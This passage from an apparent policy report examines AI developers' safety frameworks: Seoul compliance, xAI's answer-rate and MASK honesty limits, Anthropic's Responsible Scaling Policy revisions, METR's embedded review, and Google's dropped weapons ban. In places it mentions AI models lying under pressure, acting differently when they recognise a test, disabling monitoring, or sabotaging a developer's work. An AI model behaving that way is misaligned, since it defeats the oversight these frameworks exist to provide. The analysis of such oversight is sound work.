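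*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports eight failures, which matches METR's count if IBM and Samsung are included. The eight include all three Chinese signatories, but also companies from four other countries.

The Midas Project (2025) applied a stricter standard, asking whether companies had kept every part of the promise. On 19 February 2025 it reported that most of the original 16 had not. It named Mistral, Meta and xAI, although Meta and xAI had each published something. Publishing a document was the easiest duty in the Seoul text to carry out, and even on the generous count two-fifths of the signatories had not fully done it.

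### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

The Seoul text also requires companies to report publicly what their models can do and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks. A dispute about these duties began on 25 March 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the developer's description of a model and its safety tests.

A week later, a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). The article noted that Google had made a similar promise about safety reports to the White House in 2023. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini said that the release was "experimental" and that a model card would follow at the production launch. TIME reported that Google had by then offered the model to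 all its free users.

Google published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. A 17-page version published on 28 April described specific evaluations and reported "significant" but not yet dangerous gains in areas such as hacking. It also mentioned outside testers without naming them.

In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust". Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks". It told TIME that the testers had included the British government's AI Security Institute and the private organisations Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But the institute had received the model only after its release.

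PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* makes two charges. The weaker is that Google violated the spirit of the duty to assess risks before deployment. Google says it ran tests before release, and the Seoul text asks for outside evaluations only "as appropriate". The stronger charge is that Google would not tell reporters whether any government had tested the model, despite its promise to explain outsiders' role. Google answered five months after the release. The text sets no deadline for the explanation, so Google can argue that it kept its word. That defence is technically sound, but it would excuse a delay of any length.

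The letter asked Google to treat public access as deployment, publish a timetable for its safety reports, and name each outside tester with the dates of testing. Those changes would close most of the gaps that Google relied on. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a report on its Deep Research tool, and xAI did worse than Google by releasing Grok 4 that July with no safety report. PauseAI UK's director told TIME that the group singled out Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

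### xAI's draft and its missed date

xAI published its first draft framework around the opening of the French summit. The draft applied only to "future models not currently in development", so it covered nothing that xAI was selling or building at the time. xAI (2025) wrote that it planned to release an updated version within three months. It missed that date, as Dataconomy's *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline* (2025) reported in May, and the final version came out on 20 August. "We plan to" is a forecast, so the delay did not strictly break a promise in the draft. The Seoul deadline was a firmer one, and a draft that covered no existing model was a thin way to meet it.

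Yet the draft was in some ways more ambitious than its successor. In a copy dated 20 February, xAI (2025) listed six tests of dangerous knowledge or skill in biology and hacking. The limits were placeholders, written as "X%" with an example beside each. For the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory skills, the example limit was 15%. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and the best language models had reached 35.4%. All six example limits were below xAI's comparison scores. To meet them, a developer would have had to make its released models less useful to an attacker than leading models already were.

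### One in twenty and one in two

None of those six limits survived into the final Risk Management Framework. xAI (2025) kept most of the tests but attached no limits to them. It set two other conditions for releasing a model:

- "maintaining an answer rate of less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries"
- "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK"

The restricted queries concern biology and chemistry, and come from an internal test that xAI built with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. If the test had 1,000 restricted queries, a model could answer 49 of them and pass. If a model answered 4% of restricted queries, someone who asked 20 would have a 56% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.96²⁰), assuming each answer is independent of the others. One answer is rarely enough to make a weapon, and xAI tries to block several separate steps in making one. But all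 queries count equally towards the limit, so a model could refuse the mild ones, answer the most dangerous 4% and still pass.

A limit on answers has one advantage over the draft's limits on knowledge, which is that a model can keep the biological knowledge legitimate researchers need while filters block requests for help with weapons. The main problem is that outsiders can't see the queries, so they can't judge what the 5% contains.

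MASK, a public test of honesty, compares what a model answers to a neutral question with what it answers when it has a reason to lie, such as when it plays a spokesperson for a company with a faulty product. A model could lie in 499 of 1,000 such situations and still meet xAI's limit. That would not mean lying in half of ordinary conversations, because the test's situations are designed to put pressure on the model to lie. Still, few people would accept this rate from an employee. xAI also seems to have given the figure little further thought, since the draft had offered "<50%" as an example of what the limit might be.

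xAI could release a model even if it failed. It wrote that the expected benefits of a release might conceivably "outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". Its example was a model with hacking skills that would help trusted defenders more than attackers. This is a sensible exception for that case, but xAI did not limit the exception to it.

xAI also weakened some of the verbs. In February, it said it "would immediately notify" law enforcement if it learned of an imminent threat of serious harm. By August, it said it "may notify" them if it determined this was warranted.

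### xAI's reasons and its critics

xAI had reasons for its approach. It called loss-of-control scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify", and chose to measure tendencies that might make them more likely, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It acknowledged that realistic tests are hard to build, partly because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. It set no limit for hacking because outside assessments had found its models less skilled than human professionals. It also planned to add limits based on other tests.

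A more general defence is that xAI published numbers when many companies wouldn't, which gives critics a specific figure, "1 out of 2", to object to.

AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", in which a model pursues harmful aims of its own. This claim is slightly too strong, because a model that readily lies under pressure could also lie about its aims. But a model could be honest in every MASK scenario and still disable its monitoring software when given the chance, because MASK doesn't test for that behavior.

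The version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* on the forum LessWrong adds two complaints about compliance. xAI did not say whether it had met the limit on restricted queries. It also treated agentic coding, in which a model writes and runs software with little supervision, as exempt from the honesty limit, though the framework contains no such exception. The post calls the limits "near-meaningless" anyway, so even meeting them would be little evidence of safety.

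### Safety scores that rise with capability

A stricter limit might not have fixed the problem, because a test can measure the wrong thing. *Safetywashing*, the 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues mentioned earlier, examined whether popular safety tests measured anything beyond a model's general ability.

The researchers first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They rescaled the scores on each test so that no test dominated. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. That combination captured about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score.

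Finally, they checked how closely the models' capability ranking matched their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
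| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, the two main American college entrance tests. So TruthfulQA ranked models much as a test of general ability would. A developer could train a larger model, do no safety work, and announce that its truthfulness had improved. In one real example from the study, Google DeepMind reported results on a version of BBQ with unambiguous questions as a safety measure. That version mostly tests reading comprehension, and its correlation with capability was 76.8%.

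A test whose scores correlate highly with capability can still be useful, because a model that states fewer falsehoods is better in one respect, whatever the cause. But the score isn't evidence that the developer did anything for safety, and a limit based on it will become easier to meet with each new model. The negative correlation for sycophancy is more worrying, because the more capable models flattered users more. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation doesn't prove a safety test is good.

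The models in the study are now old, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones. Later work has supported the distinction between knowing the truth and telling it. Ren was also the first author of MASK (2025), and xAI's framework notes the concern behind it, that larger models may become more accurate without becoming more honest. By this standard MASK was a better choice than TruthfulQA, and xAI deserves some credit for choosing it. The limit was weak mainly because it was so high and because dishonesty under pressure is a small part of what could go wrong.

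Refusal rates can also improve without safety work. xAI writes that its models "naturally tend to refuse malicious requests" even without training data meant for safety. A hypothetical example shows how a model could meet the limit on restricted queries by a wider margin than its predecessor while doing far more harm.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted requests per year | 1 million | 10 million |
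| Share answered | 4% | 2% |
| Requests answered | 40,000 | 200,000 |
| Share of answers that would really help an attacker | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Dangerous answers per year | 40 | 2,000 |

Both models pass, and the newer one answers restricted requests half as often. But it receives ten times as many of them, and its answers are ten times as likely to be useful, so the number of dangerous answers rises fiftyfold (0.5 × 10 × 10). To keep that number at 40, the newer model could answer only 0.04% of restricted requests, or one in 2,500. A better limit would therefore tighten as models became more capable and more widely used. For instance, a developer could cut the permitted answer rate tenfold whenever a model beats expert virologists on a laboratory test.

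### The limits disappear

xAI revised its framework on 30 December 2025 to comply with California's new law on frontier AI. In that version xAI (2025) kept both limits unchanged and repeated its plan to add more. It was still testing honesty the following April, when xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) described a modified version of MASK.

Then, in a framework dated 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) removed both limits and every mention of MASK. It now releases a model only if it decides the risks are "acceptable", after considering test results, safety margins and "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". xAI refers to "risk tiers" for each type of danger but does not say where one tier ends and the next begins.

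The new version is better in several ways. It covers manipulation as well as weapons, hacking and loss of control, and it requires a full risk assessment at least once a year. xAI dropped the sentence about benefits outweighing a failed test. It also acknowledged that advanced models can already give hackers meaningful help, whereas ten months earlier it had relied on its models being less skilled than professionals. A judgment based on many kinds of evidence may well be wiser than a single score, particularly one as undemanding as the old honesty limit.

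It is also much harder to check. Under the 2025 framework, an outsider could run MASK on a Grok model and, if the model lied in 60% of cases, show that it had failed xAI's own condition for release. Nobody outside xAI can show that a model has failed a standard of "acceptable". In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute made a similar complaint about the newest frameworks from five developers, including xAI. It found them fuller than before but with "weak teeth".

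The Seoul commitments allow companies to change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish their reasons. In the June framework, xAI gives no reason for removing the two limits and does not mention that it ever had them.

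## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its dropped pause commitment

Anthropic also gave up its most demanding safety commitment, but unlike xAI it announced the change and published its reasons. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed the company to stop training or releasing more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced most of that commitment with regular reports, goals and industry-wide recommendations. Critics accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise, while the company argues that stopping unilaterally would not have helped anyone.

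### A promise to stop

Anthropic was the first developer to publish a safety framework, and 11 others followed, according to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research institute GovAI. The policy was a set of if-then commitments that worked in three steps:

1. Anthropic tested its models at set intervals for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.
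2. When a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic had to apply the matching AI Safety Level (ASL), a package of protections against misuse and theft.
3. If it could not put those protections in place, it had to stop.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the original wording of the third step: "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". This wording passed the tests for bound party, required act and condition. It also passed the cost test easily, since a developer that stops training falls further behind its rivals every week. But Anthropic itself tested the models, interpreted the results and could rewrite the policy, and no outsider could penalise it for failing to pause.

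In October 2024 Anthropic reported four lapses from the policy's first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It had changed one set of test tasks without updating the policy, and had not designed the tests in one domain to show the sixfold safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it deserves credit for publishing them. But it dealt with two of them by loosening the rules in version 2.0, released at the same time, which doubled the interval between tests to six months and dropped the sixfold margin.

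### The escape clause widens

The first version of Anthropic's policy already included an exception for an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund quote the clause, which gives the example of "a clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe is imminent unless someone stops it, in a situation where AI itself could help with the defence.

Under version 2.0 of the policy, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without "equivalent" safeguards. According to thezvi's summary, the other developer's conduct also had to pose a serious risk to the world, and Anthropic's own contribution to the risk had to be small. Anthropic would then acknowledge the danger and press the American government to regulate.

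The exception grew from covering a villain on the brink of destroying the world, which might never happen, to covering a competitor with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic could expect because such competitors are common in the industry. The exception was also easy to overlook. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, told a critic that the pause commitment was "in big bold font on the second page", whereas the escape clause was in a footnote.

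### What Anthropic will do, expects to do and recommends

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans from what it thinks every developer should do. The statements fall into four groups by strength of wording.

| Wording | Strength | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| "We will" | Duty | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against known types of chemical and biological weapons; publish a Risk Report every three to six months; commission an outside check, about once a year, on whether it followed its own procedures |
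| "We expect" | Forecast | Meet the recommended industry standard for preventing sabotage by AI systems; lead the industry in reducing risk once AI can automate research |
| "Not hard commitments" | Goal | The Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned improvements in security, alignment, safeguards and policy |
| "A frontier developer should" | Recommendation | Make a strong argument that its models will not cause a catastrophe; protect the most dangerous models from theft by governments |

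Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations unilaterally. It also attaches a caveat to each forecast, for example that it cannot make guarantees about attackers who keep adapting. These weak verbs are honest because a reader can see which statements are weak and why.

The document is less clear in its table of company plans, where Anthropic says it "will" complete ambitious security research and log all critical AI development work once AI can automate research. A footnote explains that the table only summarises commitments made elsewhere. Williams and Freund trace these items to the Roadmap, whose goals are not hard commitments, but a reader who skipped the footnote would think they were.

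The Roadmap itself constrains Anthropic to some degree. Anthropic promises to keep old versions online, report whether it met each goal, and "strive to avoid" making a goal easier just because it can't meet it. Outsiders could therefore catch Anthropic quietly lowering its goals, although the company sets them and judges whether it has met them.

### What remains of the pause

Version 3.0 still includes a promise, in an appendix, that Anthropic "will delay AI development and deployment as needed" in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

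- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- **Every competitor is careful.** It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument. It must then wait until it at least matches their overall reduction of risk.

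Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match a competitor's better safeguard if it could do so at similar cost, but not necessarily a delay.

The second situation nearly reverses the old escape clause. Version 2.0 held Anthropic to its safeguards unless a rival lacked them, while version 3.0 holds it to its rivals' standard only if every rival has them. With perfect information, the two rules would often require the same thing. But under version 2.0 the strict safeguards applied until Anthropic had a reason to lower them, whereas under version 3.0 they are optional until Anthropic has strong evidence that all its rivals have them.

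Suppose Anthropic has four competitors and is 90% sure that each can make a strong safety argument. If these judgments are independent, it is only 66% sure that all four can (0.9⁴), which is too low to count as strong evidence. One secretive competitor could therefore release Anthropic from the commitment, even if that competitor did nothing reckless. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either situation applies.

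### Risk Reports and outside review

Anthropic took on new reporting duties in the same version. In each Risk Report, it must cover every model on public sale and any internal model it thinks poses significant additional risk. It must estimate how much risk remains after safeguards, state whether a model has crossed a threshold, and explain why the benefits justify the risk.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, normally make the final decision. If a decision to proceed rests largely on the argument that other companies' models would pose much of the risk anyway, the board must also approve the report, as must the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who own no shares in Anthropic and can appoint some of its directors.

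Williams and Freund consider the reports a meaningful step forward, because a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. They know of no other leading developer that explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

The policy requires Anthropic to obtain an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that a safety researcher couldn't judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold, so it could redact most of a report without triggering a review, as long as it judged that none of its models had crossed the threshold for a highly capable model.

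The terms are good when a review does take place. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, receives a nearly complete report, and may publish criticism, including criticism of the redactions.

Anthropic has also sought reviews that the policy did not require. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work, and found in March that the report generally represented its evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) was more critical of the first Risk Report. METR found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public text. For an updated review, METR had access to five passages missing from the public version and to answers to more than two dozen questions, so readers with only the public report could not have made the same checks.

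### Guarding model weights against governments

The old policy's next security standard, ASL-4, was meant to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model's weights. Williams and Freund equate it with the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. If a model reached a threshold that required this standard and Anthropic could not meet it, the company had to pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls employees telling him they were ready to pause for this reason.

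Anthropic had already narrowed the security requirement for the level below, ASL-3. In May 2025, version 2.2 of the policy excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a foreign state, from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3. It argued that the relevant danger came from large numbers of users getting around the filters, and that few employees could steal the weights. That argument is plausible, but changing the rule so soon before first applying it invites suspicion.

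In version 3.0, RAND's fourth level appears only in the recommendations to the industry. If a model could help create new kinds of biological weapons, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and policy advice to governments. If AI could automate research, the company promises "moonshot" projects to find better ways to keep out the best-resourced attackers. The new policy therefore requires roughly the present level of protection and research into stronger protection, whereas the old one required Anthropic to halt if it couldn't defend against governments.

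In mitigation, Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place, and it had never clearly defined ASL-4, so nobody can measure exactly what it gave up. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argues that higher standards such as RAND's fifth level aren't currently possible. That is a good reason not to promise the fifth level, but it does not show that the fourth is unachievable. Thezvi worries that Anthropic will invest less in security now that failure no longer means stopping.

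### Anthropic's two reasons

Anthropic's main reason for dropping the commitment is a collective action problem. It writes that if one developer paused while the rest went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and denied that the company had made a U-turn.

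The problem is real, but it is a weaker reason for this change than it first appears. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation "has not yet arisen", and the escape clause in version 2.0 already covered it. A developer might want such a clause because of this problem, but the problem doesn't justify dropping the commitment before the clause is needed.

The second reason is better. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a halt, so Anthropic had an incentive not to admit it. A close call shortly before the rewrite illustrates the problem. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to show how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own aims. But Anthropic added that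 ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like, and it voluntarily published the report on sabotage that METR reviewed.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic can cite the episode as evidence that a company shouldn't have to judge its own close calls with so much at stake, and critics can point out that Anthropic dropped a rule just as it was about to apply. Both are right about the facts. The higher threshold still gives Anthropic an incentive to find that a model falls just short, because finding it highly capable may require an outside review or a delay.

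### What people were told

The main complaint from thezvi is that Anthropic let people rely on a promise it was not going to keep. Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to advocate voluntary measures when governments were more open to strict regulation.

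Anthropic's staff gave different answers. Hubinger maintained that he had described the policy's limits, not promised that they would never change. The policy had always allowed revisions, so Anthropic kept to its literal terms. Drake Thomas, who supports version 3.0, disputed some of Ó hÉigeartaigh's claims but conceded the central one. He wrote that the company's early text and many of its employees had presented "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments than made sense, and he counted himself among those who had acted poorly. His concession is strong evidence because he had reason to defend his employer.

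Anthropic built the ASL-3 protections, which took considerable effort, and kept them, so critics go too far when they say that AI companies never make sacrifices for safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long predicted that these promises would fail, wrote that AI companies renege "as soon as the bill comes due". Anthropic did drop its commitment to pause, which would have required a larger and less predictable sacrifice.

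Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to keep the old policy. Habryka called it "obviously unworkable" but thought people should still hold the company accountable for breaking its word. Thezvi credits Anthropic for announcing the change in advance instead of quietly breaking the commitment later.

### Are honest limits better?

Williams and Freund, whose post represents their own views and not GovAI's, disliked version 3.0 at first and came to see it more positively. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports. But they conclude that honesty about constraints is better than "commitments that won't be followed in practice". In their account, Anthropic had three options:

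1. Keep the pause commitment, actually pause when necessary, and fall behind.
2. Keep it, use the escape clause when necessary, and face a temptation to understate the extra risk.
3. Drop it, explain why, and add other measures.

They prefer the third, which is clearly better than maintaining a public promise while planning to break it, because governments and other companies may take fewer precautions if they expect Anthropic to pause. But three objections make the argument less conclusive.

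First, a promise can be useful even if the company will probably break it. Suppose, with invented figures, that Anthropic would have paused in 20% of the cases where its safeguards fell short under the old policy, and would pause in 5% under the new one. The old promise would then have produced four times as many pauses, but misled people in the other 80% of cases. Whether the extra pauses justify misleading people depends on how many relied on the promise and what they would otherwise have done. Williams and Freund thought a pause unlikely even before the change, but they note that breaking the commitment would have attracted scrutiny and possibly the attention of regulators. Dropping the commitment greatly reduced Anthropic's loss from going ahead without adequate safeguards (*L* in the earlier arithmetic).

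Second, there were more than three options. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and let an outside body decide when a rival's conduct justified an exception, which would have reduced the temptation in the second option. Williams and Freund suggest smaller unconditional promises, such as minimum spending on Roadmap goals or board approval before Anthropic releases models above a certain capability level, neither of which would have forced the company to stop competing.

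Third, Anthropic's candour in 2026 does not excuse its earlier conduct. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic gave the impression that the pause was binding and failed to correct that impression. The charge of safety washing therefore fits the period from 2023 to early 2026 better than it fits version 3.0, even though version 3.0 promises less.

### Four revisions by July

Anthropic revised the policy four more times in the next five months, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

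| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Redefines the threshold for automated research; states that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances too |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers; requires regular briefings for the Trust |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
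| 3.4 | 8 July | Revises the automated research threshold again; requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction; restricts which employees see full reports |

Anthropic's change log documents the policy's small revisions in more detail than the large one. It links to marked-up copies of versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 but lists none for version 3.0. It describes that version only as "a comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers to a separate post.

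In April, Anthropic announced that it had met two Roadmap goals by launching its moonshot security projects and completing an internal report on data retention. There were no missed goals in the log up to late May. Launching a project is much easier than making it work, but Anthropic replaced the launch goal with more detailed ones.

Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the policy doesn't cover, but this adds little because the company was already free to do so.

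The Trust's new powers matter more, because it can now request an outside review even if no model is highly capable and nothing is withheld from the report. However, such a review may be private, and thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August Risk Report.

Since version 3.4, Anthropic has had to tell the public about the existence of every redaction, but it guarantees the full report to only 200 employees instead of everyone with regular clearance. It wants to restrict highly sensitive information as the company grows. But it had relied on employees with regular clearance to object if the public version hid too much, and fewer of them can now do so.

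### A threshold that became harder to cross

Outside review becomes compulsory when a model crosses the threshold for automated research. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a model would cross it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI had plausibly doubled the rate of progress the company would expect without significant help from AI. In version 3.4, progress must also be double the fastest sustained rate ever observed without such help.

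Suppose progress once reached 1.5 units a year without AI's help, would now be 1 unit without it, and is actually 2.2 units. The model crosses the threshold in version 3.1, because 2.2 is more than twice 1, but not the one in version 3.4, which would require at least 3 units, or twice 1.5.

Anthropic says it wants the test to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which would not be happening if AI merely offset a slowdown from other causes. This distinction is reasonable, but the company made the test harder to meet as its models were approaching it.

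The August Risk Report covered models as of 15 July, a week after the change. In the public text, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public text was consistent with the central estimate but omitted how close that estimate was to two.

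Readers learned this because METR had seen both versions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR carried out that review during a much closer inspection of the company. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment, desks and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

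METR controls what it concludes and publishes, and Anthropic cannot veto its findings. But Anthropic can require METR to redact confidential details within predefined categories, and it decides what falls within them. The headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) announced that the company would not be able to silence the evaluators. This is true of their conclusions, but Anthropic can keep some of the supporting evidence from being published.

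The first results appeared on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took about two and a half full-time equivalent staff. METR held about 15 interviews and accepted no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

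METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact anything not already public, a broader scope than the predefined categories in the October announcement. METR could state its main conclusions freely, disclose that redactions had occurred and say whether its findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

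These terms are better than those of an earlier METR pilot with several companies, covered in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Participants in that pilot could withdraw partway through for any reason, and METR noted redactions explicitly only when it considered them highly relevant. Readers of the November assessment must still largely trust METR's judgment, because they can't examine most of the evidence behind it.

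Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued in September that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The concern about social ties is fair, but METR has twice published conclusions about automated research that were less favourable than Anthropic's own. The concern about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but a bank has no power to remove its examiners.

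No version of the policy up to 3.4 requires embedded evaluators, so Anthropic could end the arrangement without breaching the policy, though doing so would break Amodei's pledge. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

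## Bans on military use at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

In February 2026, on the day Anthropic dropped most of its pause commitment, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, about two restrictions the company would not give up. The restrictions barred the military from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. Google and OpenAI had once restricted military work more broadly, but OpenAI narrowed its ban in 2024 and Google deleted its ban on weapons in 2025.

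Google promised not to build certain things, while OpenAI set a rule for its customers. Anthropic's two limits were contract terms for work with one customer, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. A ban does poorly on the cost test if it forbids nothing that the law allows.

### Google's four exclusions

Google wrote its list after a revolt by its own staff. In 2017 it had joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage, and the following spring thousands of employees signed a letter asking it to leave. Google decided not to renew the contract. On 7 June 2018 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published *AI at Google: our principles*, which listed four kinds of AI that the company would not design or deploy:

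- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless Google believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help someone do so
- surveillance technologies "violating internationally accepted norms"
- technologies whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

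The ban on weapons was a real commitment because it named Google as the party, used a firm verb and ruled out work that is legal and pays well. But whether the ban covered a technology depended largely on that technology's main purpose. Software that finds vehicles in drone footage is mainly a tool for analysis, even if an officer then uses the results to choose targets. Google could therefore arguably have continued with Maven under the list, even though Maven had prompted it. Pichai also wrote that Google would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue.

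The other three exclusions were looser. Google did not say which surveillance norms it meant, and it could build a harmful technology if it judged the benefits large enough. No one outside the company was responsible for ruling on these questions, and Google warned on its principles page that the list might evolve.

Still, the list seems to have affected at least one large decision. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its AI principles, though it also lacked some of the government certifications the contract required. By December 2022 it was one of four companies sharing a successor contract worth up to $9 billion.

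### What replaced the list

Google removed all four exclusions on 4 February 2025. Its new principles cover bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration. Google now says it will use "appropriate human oversight", due diligence and feedback to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility, and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It also says it develops AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks.

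The new text drops the bans on weapons and surveillance and keeps the first and fourth exclusions only as factors for Google to weigh. It is hard to think of a lawful product that the text would clearly stop Google from selling.

James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave the reasons in a blog post the same day. They described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead in AI. They wrote that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security. They also pointed out that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people.

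The first argument supports working with armed forces, but the 2018 list already allowed that. Someone can want democracies to lead in AI and still decline to make weapons, so dropping the weapons ban needed a separate argument, which the post did not make. The second argument is stronger, because a chatbot that writes recipes and also summarises intelligence has no principal purpose, and a rule that depends on principal purpose no longer works well for classifying Google's products. Google could have dealt with this by banning particular uses, as Anthropic did.

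In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That December, Google's Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The order covers new contracts with any supplier, including Google, which no longer has a published ban that would conflict with it.

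### OpenAI's deleted phrase

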